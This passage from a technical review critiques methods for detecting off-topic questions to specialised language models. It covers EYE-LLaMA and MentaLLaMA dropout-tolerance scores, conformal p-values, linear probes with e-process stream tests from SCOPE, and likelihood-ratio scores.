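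Gupta and colleagues point out that the attempts are independent and can run in parallel. Each run of their 7-billion-weight models needs about 7 GB of graphics memory at 8-bit precision. Running every attempt at once saves time but uses more memory and loses the saving from stopping early.

In either case, the specialist must write a complete answer and then rewrite it several times before the detector can give a result. A Mahalanobis score needs only the hidden states from reading the question. *SCOPE* (2026), which presents a detector based on linear probes, argues that a language-model service needs a lightweight check before generation, but dropout tolerance cannot provide one. Calibrating on 999 questions could take nearly 19,000 generations, although the operator needs to do this only once for each version of the specialist.

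### The reported results

The in-domain questions came from the datasets behind the two specialist models, EyeQA for EYE-LLaMA and IMHI for MentaLLaMA. In each of five runs, Gupta and colleagues used a random 20% of these questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The standard deviation across runs was typically as low as 0.001. But any two runs share about 80% of their test questions, so this figure is weak evidence of how much the results would vary on new questions.

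The paper does not report whether the specialised models had seen the calibration and test questions during fine-tuning. If they had, the two sets of questions would still be exchangeable with each other, so the false-alarm bound would hold in the experiment. But it might fail for real users, whose questions would be less familiar to the models. The AUROC could also be too high for the same reason.

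The two out-of-domain sets were MedMCQA, the collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and COVID-QA, which has 2,019 questions that biomedical experts wrote about 147 scientific articles. Each COVID-QA question comes with a passage from its article. These passages average about 6,000 tokens, which exceeds Llama 2's context window of 4,096, and Gupta and colleagues do not report whether they included them.

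The table gives their AUROCs. The "raw score" rows use the novelty score directly, without a calibration set.

| Detector | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Raw score, layer 15 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Raw score, layer 22 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
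| p-value, layer 15 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| p-value, layer 22 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote of three layers | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Merged p-value | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

They also tested each specialist on the other's data. MentaLLaMA reached 0.93 on the eye questions, and EYE-LLaMA reached 0.82 on the mental-health posts.

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 2% to 37% over the baselines. The larger figure matches the gap between the merged p-value and the raw layer-7 score for EYE-LLaMA on MedMCQA, 0.91 against 0.54. Merging three layers added 0.06 and 0.08 over the best single-layer p-value for EYE-LLaMA, and 0.02 in both tests of MentaLLaMA. For MentaLLaMA, an operator could use layer 7 alone and avoid two thirds of the extra generations.

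Every baseline in the table is a variant of dropout tolerance. Gupta and colleagues did not compare dropout tolerance with Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, a likelihood ratio, or a simple confidence measure. The results therefore don't show that switching off neurons detects more than a method that needs almost no compute. Results from other studies can't provide the missing comparison, since they use different specialist models and in-domain data.

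The lack of a simple baseline matters most for MentaLLaMA. Its in-domain inputs are social-media posts with an instruction, and its out-of-domain inputs are medical questions. These differ in layout and style as well as subject, so a detector that used only layout and style might also do well.

It is also unclear how often the flagged answers would have been wrong. *EYE-Llama, an in-domain large language model for ophthalmology* reports an accuracy of 0.96 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions not limited to eyes. A specialised model that does well on PubMedQA might also answer some of the COVID-19 questions correctly.

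### Merging rules and calibration size

Gupta and colleagues also compared four rules for merging the p-values from the three layers:

| Test | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

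The rule for combining the layers' p-values makes little difference for MentaLLaMA but a large one for EYE-LLaMA. On COVID-QA, Bonferroni did worse than layer 7 alone (0.67 against 0.77). Bonferroni depends only on the smallest p-value, so one unusual result in a weak layer can outweigh the results from the other two.

The incorrect factor for the harmonic mean affects only the false-alarm rate, not these AUROCs, because multiplying all the merged p-values by the same number does not change their ranking. The main results use the arithmetic mean, which was the best of the four on the test data. If Gupta and colleagues chose it for that reason, the main results are slightly optimistic.

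A smaller calibration set lowered the AUROC for MentaLLaMA on COVID-QA. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the method needs a large, representative calibration set, and list this as a limitation.

### A p-value should not beat its own score

The largest problem in the results is the difference between the raw scores and the single-layer p-values. For EYE-LLaMA on COVID-QA, the raw layer-7 score has an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, but the p-value computed from it has an AUROC of 0.77.

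With a fixed calibration set, a single-layer p-value depends only on the question's score, and a higher score never gives a higher p-value. AUROC depends only on the order of the inputs, so converting the scores into p-values should leave it almost unchanged.

Converting scores to p-values can raise or lower the AUROC only by creating ties. Two different scores get the same p-value if no calibration score equals the lower one or falls between the two. But dropout tolerance takes only about six values, and a calibration set of reasonable size should include every common one, so new ties should be rare.

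All twelve comparisons in the table still favour the p-value, by 0.03 to 0.29, so something else must differ between the two evaluations. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the gap, and they describe the raw score only as a baseline without a false-alarm guarantee.

The majority vote's low score is also puzzling. Varying ε for a vote among three layers is the same as ranking questions by their middle p-value. For MentaLLaMA on COVID-QA, the three layers score 0.93, 0.78 and 0.74 separately and averaging the layers gives 0.95, yet the vote scores only 0.55. Gupta and colleagues don't explain this result either.

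These inconsistencies affect the hypothesis as well as the detector. The raw score tests most directly whether in-domain answers survive more damage. For EYE-LLaMA on COVID-QA, its AUROC was 0.53, 0.48 and 0.48 in the three layers, so in-domain answers were no more robust than the others. If the p-value rows are correct instead, the hypothesis has much more support. Recomputing both rows from the same questions and stored scores would show which is right.

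### Can the detector raise an alarm at 5%?

Switching off neurons five at a time leaves only six possible scores in a layer. The highest belongs to questions whose answers change at the first step. If a share a of the n calibration questions also changed at the first step, a new question with the highest score ties with all of them, and its p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{na+1}{n+1} \approx a$$

This is the smallest p-value the layer can produce, so the layer can flag anything at ε = 0.05 only if no more than about 5% of in-domain answers change at the first step.

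The only published evidence on this comes from a test in which Gupta and colleagues varied the upper limit on neurons in layer 15 of EYE-LLaMA, using a subset of the in-domain questions. The share of answers that changed was 59% with a limit of 10 neurons, 78% with a limit of 30, and 81% with a limit of 50.

Suppose the method switches off the most active neurons first. The first two steps of a 30-neuron run are then the same as a 10-neuron run, and 59% of all answers change in those two steps. That is 76% (59/78) of the answers that change at some point in the run. The layer could flag a question at the 5% level only if at most 5% of the answers that change did so with five neurons off and at least 71% did so only with ten off, which is very unlikely. If the 76% were split evenly between the two steps, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.38.

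If neurons are switched off in ascending order of activity, as the footnote says, the first five to go would be the 26th to 30th most active in a 30-neuron run, but the 6th to 10th in a 10-neuron run. The 59% would then be little guide to the first steps of a 30-neuron run, because the two runs start with different neurons. Removing the five least active neurons on the list might change fewer than 5% of in-domain answers, in which case the layer could raise an alarm. The paper does not report how many answers changed at each step, so it is unclear whether this happens.

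Doubling the mean of the three p-values makes the condition stricter. At ε = 0.05, the mean must be no more than 0.025, so at most 2.5% of in-domain answers, averaged across the three layers, can change at the first step. If the changes were spread evenly over the six steps, the smallest p-value in each layer would be about 0.17 and the smallest merged p-value about 0.33, so the detector would flag nothing at any ε below 0.33.

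This can happen even when the AUROC is high. Suppose 12% of in-domain answers and all out-of-domain answers change at the first step. Each out-of-domain question then scores higher than 88% of in-domain questions and ties with the other 12%, which gives an AUROC of 0.88 + 0.12/2 = 0.94. This equals the published AUROC for layer 7 of MentaLLaMA on MedMCQA. But every out-of-domain question would have a p-value of about 0.12, so the detector would detect none of them at ε = 0.05.

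The false-alarm bound holds despite tied scores, even after merging. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that the standard merging rules also hold for p-values that take only a few values. Switching off one neuron at a time would give more distinct scores but could take five times as many generations. A smoother score might be the drop in the probability that the damaged model gives to the original answer. This would produce few ties and require no new answers or judge.

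### Layers without a score

Some answers do not change even with all 30 neurons switched off. On EYE-LLaMA's calibration questions, 91% of answers changed when the neurons were in layer 7, 74% when they were in layer 15 and 56% when they were in layer 22. Gupta and colleagues suggest that early layers are more sensitive because they are crucial for understanding the question.

When an answer survives in a layer, the detector treats that layer's score as undefined and merges only the p-values from the other layers. If the answer survives in all three, the detector accepts the question. This happened for 3% of EYE-LLaMA's questions. Accepting these questions cannot cause a false alarm, but the detector will miss any that are out of domain.

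Skipping individual layers is a bigger problem for the guarantee. Vovk and Wang's result assumes that every question has all K p-values. Here, the number of p-values depends on the question, and the missing ones are not missing at random.

The bound can fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 2.3% of in-domain answers change only in layer 7, another 2.3% only in layer 15, and another 2.3% only in layer 22, always at the first step. All other in-domain answers change in every layer, but later. In each layer, 95.4% of questions have a score, and 2.3/95.4, or 2.4%, of those have the highest score. A question from any of the three small groups therefore has a single p-value of about 0.024, which becomes 0.048 when doubled. At ε = 0.05, the detector flags all three groups, so its false-alarm rate is 6.9%.

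Real questions are unlikely to divide so neatly, and EYE-LLaMA's measured false-alarm rate stayed below ε. But the published proof no longer covers the detector because of the rule for missing scores.

Giving every surviving answer the lowest novelty score restores the bound, because each question then has three valid p-values. The published pseudocode in effect does this. It leaves the loop with i = 30 and computes a score whether or not the answer has changed, which contradicts the text. But the lowest score has a p-value of 1. If the answer to an off-topic question survives in even one layer, the doubled mean of the three p-values is at least 0.67, and the detector will never flag the question at a useful ε.

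Combining the layers before calibration would be better because it preserves the bound without any doubling. The developers could add up the neurons needed in the three layers, counting 35 for a layer where the answer survives, and treat a low total as the sign of an out-of-domain question. The total can take up to 19 values instead of six, so there would be fewer ties, and the method would need no extra generations.

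### False alarms on MentaLLaMA

Gupta and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate at values of ε from 0 to 0.5. The rate stayed below ε throughout for EYE-LLaMA, but exceeded it in some cases at the higher values for MentaLLaMA. Their project page omits this exception and describes the rates as consistently below ε.

A false-alarm rate below ε is a weak result on its own, because a detector that never raises an alarm also achieves it. The detection rate at the same ε would be more informative, but the paper does not list it.

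Gupta and colleagues attribute the excess to calibration data that do not represent the training distribution well enough, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The bound holds if the calibration questions are exchangeable with the in-domain test questions, whether or not they resemble the training data. A random split ensures this exchangeability. With a small calibration set, the false-alarm rate can still exceed ε in a particular run.

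The merging step may also have contributed. The text includes the factor of 2 for the arithmetic mean, but the line of pseudocode that merges the p-values leaves it out. At ε = 0.5, the detector with the factor flags a question when the mean of its three p-values is at most 0.25. If the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, this happens for 25% of in-domain questions when the layers always agree and about 7% when they are independent, both far below ε. Without the factor, the threshold for the mean is 0.5, so the detector flags half of in-domain questions in both cases, and a small random deviation could push the rate above ε.

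At ε = 0.05, the version without the factor would flag 5% of in-domain questions if the layers always agreed and about 0.06% if they were independent. It would therefore tend to stay within the bound at low ε and come close to exceeding it at high ε, much like the published results for MentaLLaMA. This similarity does not prove that Gupta and colleagues left out the factor in their experiments, and skipped layers could also have raised the rate. Operators would benefit from checking the code, because a plain mean only guarantees a false-alarm rate below 2ε.

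An operator would rarely choose an ε near 0.5, so the excess has little practical importance. It still matters because a correctly doubled mean should have been far from the limit at that ε.

### Multiple-choice questions change more easily

The format of a question also affects how easily its answer changes. In the test with different limits on layer 15, Gupta and colleagues grouped EYE-LLaMA's in-domain questions by the limits at which the answer changed, and counted the multiple-choice questions in three of the groups:

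| When the answer changed | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|
| At limits of 10, 30 and 50 | 41% |
| At limits of 30 and 50, but not 10 | 17% |
| Only at a limit of 50 | 10% |

The trend is clear, although the first group had 500 questions and the last only 54. One likely reason is that switching from one option to another is an obvious change, whereas a long explanation can lose some detail and still count as similar.

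All the questions in MedMCQA are multiple-choice, and all those in COVID-QA are open. Gupta and colleagues note, as an interesting observation, that this fits their better results on MedMCQA. This difference in format also weakens the evidence that the detector recognises unfamiliar subjects, because a multiple-choice question would tend to get a high novelty score even if it were about eyes.

EYE-LLaMA's results suggest that format affects detection. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on MedMCQA's exam questions from other branches of medicine but only 0.82 on mental-health posts, which should be easier to detect because they differ from eye questions in both style and subject. Format cannot explain everything, since the detector also reached 0.83 on the open questions in COVID-QA. For MentaLLaMA, the AUROCs on the two out-of-domain sets differed by only 0.01.

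Because of their format, in-domain multiple-choice questions may also account for most of the false alarms, even if the average rate stays below ε. The operator can usually recognise this format from the question itself, so a separate calibration set for these questions would keep their false-alarm rate within the bound.

Gupta and colleagues could have run a fairer test with the ophthalmology questions they removed from MedMCQA before using the rest as out-of-domain data for EYE-LLaMA. Those questions come from the same exams and have the same four-option format as the rest, so they could have served as the in-domain data, provided that EYE-LLaMA had not trained on them. An AUROC close to 0.91 on that test would mean that the detector responds to the subject, while a much lower one would mean that it had mostly been recognising exam questions.

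## Linear probes at a chosen layer, and tests on a stream of requests

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. It can flag a question before the model starts to answer, whereas dropout tolerance can require up to 18 extra answers. In *SCOPE* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues trained probes to recognise off-topic requests and calibrated them with conformal prediction. They also built a test of whether a stream of requests is flagged too often to be in-domain. The probes detected nearly all off-topic requests in some tests and did no better than chance in others, apparently depending on which off-topic examples they were trained on.

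Unlike a Mahalanobis score, a probe needs sample out-of-domain requests for training. The models were also general-purpose, such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and had not been fine-tuned on the in-domain data, so the results may not carry over to specialised models.

### Training the probe and choosing its layer

The probe reads the last token's hidden state z_ℓ(x) in layer ℓ and computes

$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_\ell^{\top} z_\ell(x) + b_\ell)}}$$

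Logistic regression chooses the weights w_ℓ and the constant b_ℓ so that the score is close to 1 for out-of-domain examples and close to 0 for in-domain ones. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe in every layer, using 70% of the in-domain data and 70% of the sample out-of-domain data.
2. Compute each probe's AUROC with the other 30% of the out-of-domain sample, and keep the layer with the highest value.
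3. Score another 10% of the in-domain data and set the threshold τ so that about 5% of these scores exceed it.
4. Flag a new request if its score is above τ.

The last 20% of the in-domain data is for testing. The threshold is set using only in-domain data, so the false-alarm bound holds even if the out-of-domain sample is unrepresentative. A poor sample reduces only the detection rate. Li and colleagues state the bound as ε + 1/(n + 1) for n calibration examples, which is slightly looser than the ε derived earlier.

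The probe adds little delay. In their measurements, reading a request took 9.6 milliseconds without the probe and 9.8 with it. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses probes to detect hallucinations, points out that a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, while a probe with several layers can compute the answer itself. A successful linear probe therefore shows that the information is easy to read from the model. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes, but a detector can work even if the model doesn't use it.

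There is good reason to probe layers other than the last. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, and the best was often about halfway through the model. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. They scored the probes on a scale where 1 is the best possible ranking and 0 is chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.63 in a middle layer and 0.54 in a top layer. When the training data came from a mixture of other datasets, the scores fell to 0.46 and 0.26.

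These results also show a weakness in step 2. The out-of-domain examples used to choose the layer come from the same source as those used to train the probe, so the comparison doesn't test how well each layer handles an unfamiliar source. If the source is easy to recognise, many layers may have an AUROC near 1, and the choice then depends on tiny differences. Step 2 also reuses the in-domain examples the probe was trained on, which favours layers where the probe has memorised them. Neither problem affects the false-alarm bound, because the calibration examples are separate.

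### The comparison on Llama 2

Li and colleagues compared the probe with five other detectors on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Two of these use the model's output. Maximum softmax probability treats a low top probability as a sign of unfamiliar input, and the energy score combines the raw output scores. The mean-difference score projects the hidden state onto the line between the in-domain mean and the out-of-domain mean, so it also needs out-of-domain examples. The table gives AUROCs for five in-domain datasets.

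| Detector | Film reviews | Newsgroups | CLINC150 banking | CLINC150 travel | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Cosine distance | 0.996 | 0.866 | 0.534 | 0.636 | 0.418 |
| Maximum probability | 0.636 | 0.799 | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.468 |
| Energy | 0.560 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.920 | 0.418 |
| Mean difference | 0.997 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
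| Linear probe | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

The probe's advantage was largest on the three datasets of customer requests. On Banking77, a set of questions to a bank covering 77 intents, when both methods were set to catch 95% of the out-of-domain questions, the probe also flagged 18% of the in-domain ones and Mahalanobis distance flagged 83%.

The comparison is uneven because four of the other detectors had no out-of-domain examples to learn from. The mean-difference score used both out-of-domain examples and a chosen layer, but on CLINC150 banking it did only about as well as Mahalanobis distance. The probe's gain there therefore seems to come more from fitting a full linear boundary to labelled examples than from the choice of layer.

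Some of the distance baselines also look weak. Liu and colleagues got higher AUROCs from the original LLaMA, also without fine-tuning, on what appear to be similar tests, in which half the intents in a CLINC150 domain are in-domain. On banking, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.896 and cosine distance 0.891, compared with 0.799 and 0.534 here. The model and the choice of intents could explain part of the difference. The probe would still beat these higher baselines, but by a smaller margin.

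After calibration at ε = 0.05, the probe caught every out-of-domain input in four of the datasets and 94% of them in Banking77. The measured false-alarm rate was between 1.1% and 4.5% on four datasets but 8.6% on CLINC150 banking. The higher rate is consistent with the guarantee, because with only about 100 calibration examples the false-alarm rate can exceed 5% by that much.

### Six kinds of test stream

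In the comparison on Llama 2, Li and colleagues do not name the out-of-domain data. A second set of experiments specifies both the out-of-domain examples that trained the probe and the stream that tested it:

| Test | In-domain data | Out-of-domain training examples | Test stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-domain | Film-review sentences | RTE sentence pairs | WMT14 translation data |
| Transfer | Newsgroup posts | TREC questions | MNLI sentence pairs |
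| Related domain | CLINC150 travel requests | A nearby part of CLINC150 | CLINC150 banking requests |
| Close intents | 38 Banking77 intents | Other Banking77 questions | 39 other Banking77 intents |
| Paraphrases | The same 38 intents | Newsgroup posts | 500 reworded in-domain questions |
| In-domain control | Film-review sentences | RTE sentence pairs | More film-review sentences |

They also computed the distance scores in the layer chosen for the probe. The next table shows each detector's AUROC, followed by the share of the stream it flagged at the calibrated 5% threshold. A good detector should flag few requests in the control and, for most services, few paraphrases. The last column is for a score based on switching off units at random.

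| Test | Linear probe | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Random dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-domain | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.99, 98% | 0.83, 81% |
| Transfer | 0.75, 40% | 0.84, 0% | 0.80, 0% | 0.74, 32% |
| Related domain | 0.98, 94% | 0.99, 92% | 0.94, 67% | 0.78, 37% |
| Close intents | 0.45, 4% | 0.70, 18% | 0.60, 9% | 0.46, 4% |
| Paraphrases | 0.60, 13% | 1.00, 100% | 0.95, 73% | 0.58, 14% |
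| In-domain control | 0.50, 6% | 0.50, 5% | 0.50, 5% | 0.49, 6% |

In the control test, no detector distinguishes new film-review sentences from old ones, and each flags about 5% of the new ones, as expected. Mahalanobis distance matches the probe on the far-domain and related-domain tests without training on out-of-domain examples, so the probe's advantage on Llama 2 isn't general. The probe performed similarly on seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, with nearly perfect results on the far-domain test and much worse results on close intents.

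### An AUROC of 0.84 and no detections

In the transfer test, Mahalanobis distance ranks a random MNLI pair above a random newsgroup post 84% of the time (an AUROC of 0.84), yet it flags none of the pairs. This can happen because AUROC depends on all the newsgroup posts, while the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring 5%. For example, if 16% of the posts score higher than every MNLI pair and the other 84% score lower than every pair, the AUROC is 0.84. The threshold lies within that top 16%, so no pair reaches it.

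Newsgroup posts are a likely source of such extreme scores, since they range from one-line replies to long texts with quotations and computer code. MNLI pairs are shorter and more alike, so their distances may all be similar and moderately high. The probe has a lower AUROC than Mahalanobis distance but flags 40% of the pairs, because more of its scores are extreme. However, that figure had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across five random seeds, so an operator couldn't rely on it.

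The choice of layer may also have hurt Mahalanobis distance. In the transfer test, the distance score had to use the layer where a probe best separated newsgroup posts from TREC questions. The LLaMA study by Liu and colleagues did not choose a layer with a probe, and there Mahalanobis distance caught every MNLI pair at the same false-alarm rate, also with newsgroup posts as the in-domain data. A team that wants to use Mahalanobis distance should choose a layer that suits that score.

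### Paraphrases that keep the intent

In the paraphrase test, Qwen2.5-14B reworded 500 in-domain banking questions without changing what the customer wanted, and Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged all of them as out-of-domain. In the close-intent test, where the customer wanted something outside the service, it flagged only 18% of the questions. It was therefore far more sensitive to a change in wording than to a change in intent.

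Mahalanobis distance does not account for which differences matter to the service. A small but consistent change of style can produce a large score if in-domain questions hardly vary in that direction. This could affect a language model's paraphrases, which probably share many habits of style.

The probe flagged only 13% of the paraphrases because it had learned to separate banking questions from newsgroup posts, and a reworded banking question still looks like a banking question. But 13% is more than twice the permitted false-alarm rate. The bound doesn't apply to the paraphrases because they are not exchangeable with the calibration questions.

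*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning should detect harmful shifts and ignore those that barely affect performance. A bank's assistant that turned away every reworded question would fail that test if it could still have answered them. One model wrote all the paraphrases, and people's own rewordings might stay closer to the original questions. An operator could reduce these false alarms by including paraphrases in both the calibration set and the data used to fit the distance score.

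### Why the probe scored 0.96 and 0.45 on the same dataset

On Banking77, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 in the Llama 2 comparison but only 0.45 in the test with close intents, most likely because it had trained on examples of the same outside intents in the first case but not in the second.

The appendix of *SCOPE* partly supports this. For the test with close intents, it describes the probe's out-of-domain examples as a training split of Banking77 and the test stream as "39 held-out intents". The Mahalanobis results also support it, because that score uses no out-of-domain examples and its AUROC hardly changed between the two experiments, from 0.67 to 0.70. The test questions were therefore probably about equally hard in both, and only the usefulness of the probe's training changed.

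The numbers don't quite fit, however. The 38 in-domain intents and 39 test intents account for all 77, leaving no other outside intents for training. If the training split contained the same 39 intents, the probe should have done about as well as before, which would leave the 0.45 unexplained. The probe may instead have been trained on newsgroup posts, as it was for the paraphrases. It would then classify all banking questions as in-domain, which would fit the 4% it flagged.

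In similar experiments on answer correctness, Stacey and colleagues found that a change of dataset altered how the information in the hidden states related to correctness. New probes trained on the new data could still recover that information. On the short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.63 to 0.32 when it was trained on a single dataset for a different task. A simple confidence measure that needs no training scored 0.57 throughout.

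An operator should therefore test a probe on off-topic intents that were missing from its training data. An eye clinic, for example, could train the probe on questions about the heart and lungs and test it on questions about the kidney. If detection drops sharply, the operator shouldn't expect the 0.96 on Banking77 to hold for real traffic.

### Testing a whole stream

One flagged request is weak evidence of a problem, because the detector also flags up to about 5% of in-domain requests. Li and colleagues test whether the flagging rate over a stream of requests exceeds this bound. They use an e-process, a running product that cannot grow on average when the rate is within the bound.

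Let b be that bound, and let p₁ be a higher flagging rate, chosen in advance, that the operator expects from an out-of-domain stream. The product E starts at 1. Each request multiplies it by

$$e_t = \begin{cases} p_1/b & \text{if the detector flags the request} \\ (1-p_1)/(1-b) & \text{if the detector accepts it} \end{cases}$$

These factors compare how well the two rates predict each result. If the true probability of a flag is q, the average factor is

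$$q\,\frac{p_1}{b} + (1-q)\,\frac{1-p_1}{1-b}$$

This equals 1 when q = b and is smaller when q is below b, so the mean of the product never rises above its starting value of 1. If the operator freezes the product the first time it reaches 20, its mean is still at most 1. If a share c of in-domain streams reach 20, they contribute at least 20c to that mean, so c is at most 1/20.

In general, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician who, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), first formulated this kind of betting process in 1939. The operator can therefore check the product after every request without raising the risk of a false alarm above α. The requests need not be independent, as long as the probability of flagging each one is at most b regardless of what happened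 before.

The assumed rate p₁ affects how quickly the test reacts. For example, suppose b = 0.05, the threshold is 20, and the detector flags one request in five.

| | Assumed rate 0.2 | Assumed rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for a flagged request | 4 | 10 |
| Factor for an accepted request | 0.842 | 0.526 |
| Product of one flag and four acceptances | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average change in ln E per request | +0.140 | −0.053 |

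With an assumed rate of 0.2, the product typically doubles every five requests. Since ln 20 is about 3.00, the product reaches 20 after about 3.00/0.140 = 21 requests. The average wait is a few requests longer because the product usually overshoots 20.

With an assumed rate of 0.5, the typical product shrinks even though one request in five is flagged. An early run of flags could still take it past 20, but otherwise it tends towards zero. Growth is fastest when the assumed rate equals the true one. An operator who doesn't know the true rate should therefore avoid setting p₁ too high.

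Li and colleagues use b slightly above 0.05, p₁ = 0.30 and a threshold of 100. With these settings, the product typically grows only if the detector flags more than about 15% of requests. If it flags every request, the product crosses the threshold after three.

Crossing the e-process threshold is evidence only that the detector flags the stream more often than the in-domain bound allows. This can happen even when the detector misses most out-of-domain questions. In the test with close intents, Mahalanobis distance missed 82% of them, yet 76% of the streams crossed the threshold.

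A shift in the middle of a stream also takes longer to detect. In the example with b = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.2, the product typically falls to about 0.00008 over 100 in-domain requests. If the flagging rate then rises to 0.2, the product needs about 89 more requests to reach 20, compared with about 21 if the rate had been 0.2 from the start. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this delay in a related test by placing no bet while the evidence for a shift is weak. *SCOPE* used streams that were of one kind from the start, so its results don't include this delay.

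### One threshold for many requests

The argument for the e-process requires the probability of a flag to be at most b after any history of earlier requests. Conformal calibration doesn't guarantee this, because it bounds the false-alarm rate only on average over calibration sets, and every request in the stream is compared with the same threshold, which may be too low.

The gap can be calculated exactly for independent in-domain requests with continuous scores. The true false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold then follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, as explained earlier. If k is ε(n + 1) rounded down, and the detector has flagged f of the first t requests, the probability that it flags the next one is

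$$P(\text{next is flagged}) = \frac{k+f}{n+1+t}$$

With 99 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, k is 5 and the first request has a 5% chance of being flagged. If the detector flags it, the chance for the second rises to 6/101, or 5.9%, because a flag makes it more likely that the threshold is too low. After two flags, the chance for the third is 7/102, or 6.9%. This exceeds even the looser bound in *SCOPE*, which is 6% for 99 examples. The condition for the e-process therefore fails on ordinary in-domain traffic, and the stated limit on false certificates doesn't follow.

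Combining evidence from many requests can make this problem much worse. Bates and colleagues analysed Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values, for large datasets with three new inputs per calibration example. A test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 20.5% of the time. For the worst 10% of calibration sets, the rate was at least 71.7%. Shaer and colleagues also found too many false alarms when they compared a stream with a fixed reference set without correction, especially when the set was small.

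The in-domain control in *SCOPE* shows little sign of the problem. With the probe, 2% of the control streams crossed a threshold that at most 1% were meant to cross. But this is a weak check, because the streams were 20 reorderings of the same decisions for each of five seeds, so they tested only five thresholds. The calibration sets were also fairly large, at about 500 examples. This gives the true false-alarm rate a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a rate near the 15% needed for steady growth would be extremely unlikely. The default settings therefore make false certificates rare in practice, although the proof doesn't cover them.

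An operator can repair the proof by setting b to an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of the threshold actually in use. With 99 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, setting b = 0.09 makes the e-process valid for about 95% of calibration sets. In the earlier example, the e-process then takes about 53 requests to reach a value of 20, instead of 21 requests. With 999 examples, b can be about 0.062, and the e-process reaches 20 after about 28 requests. The total risk of a false certificate is at most 10%, with 5% from an unlucky calibration set and 5% from the e-process itself.

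Shaer and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a test that uses the whole distribution of scores. They subtract from each bet the largest gain that errors in the reference set could produce. On corrupted photographs, their test detected shifts faster than the standard method when the reference set had about 500 examples or more. A paper on wireless networks in the *Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to a threshold event, which is closer to the flags in *SCOPE*.

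Both corrections can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a general limit on the error of an estimated distribution. That limit is loose for rare events. With 500 examples and 90% confidence, it would raise b from 0.05 to about 0.105, whereas the Beta distribution for a single threshold gives about 0.063. The Beta limit is therefore the better choice for an operator who tests only flags.

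The standard method adds each new request to the reference set instead of keeping the set fixed. The equivalent for flags replaces b at each step with the updated probability (k + f)/(n + 1 + t). The mean of the product, averaged over calibration sets, then stays at 1 on in-domain traffic. However, out-of-domain requests also enter the calculation. If the detector flags 4 of the first 20 requests, the probability used for the next one rises from 0.05 to 9/120, or 0.075, so each further flag adds less evidence.

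## Comparing the specialist with its base model, and with trained filters

Besides using hidden states, a team can get a novelty score by comparing the probabilities that the specialist and its base model give to a text, checking answers against a separate guide model, or training a filter on labelled examples. Some of these methods detect off-topic text almost perfectly in published tests, but those tests did not include conformal detectors.

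### Why raw likelihood fails

A language model gives a text of T tokens the probability

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The obvious detector, which flags texts with a low probability, can fail badly. Zhang and colleagues tried it with Llama 2 (7B), using newsgroup posts as the in-domain data and film-review sentences from SST-2 as the out-of-domain data. The AUROC was 0.008, so a review sentence almost always had a higher probability than a post. It is unclear from their notation whether the probability came from the base model or the fine-tuned one, but the problem affects both.

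Length causes this, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1 and the posts are much longer than the sentences. A ten-token sentence with a probability of 0.1 per token has an overall probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A 200-token post with a probability of 0.5 per token has an overall probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, even though each of its tokens was easier to predict.

### Dividing by the base model's probability

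The likelihood ratio corrects for this by comparing two models on the same text:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{specialist}}(x)}$$

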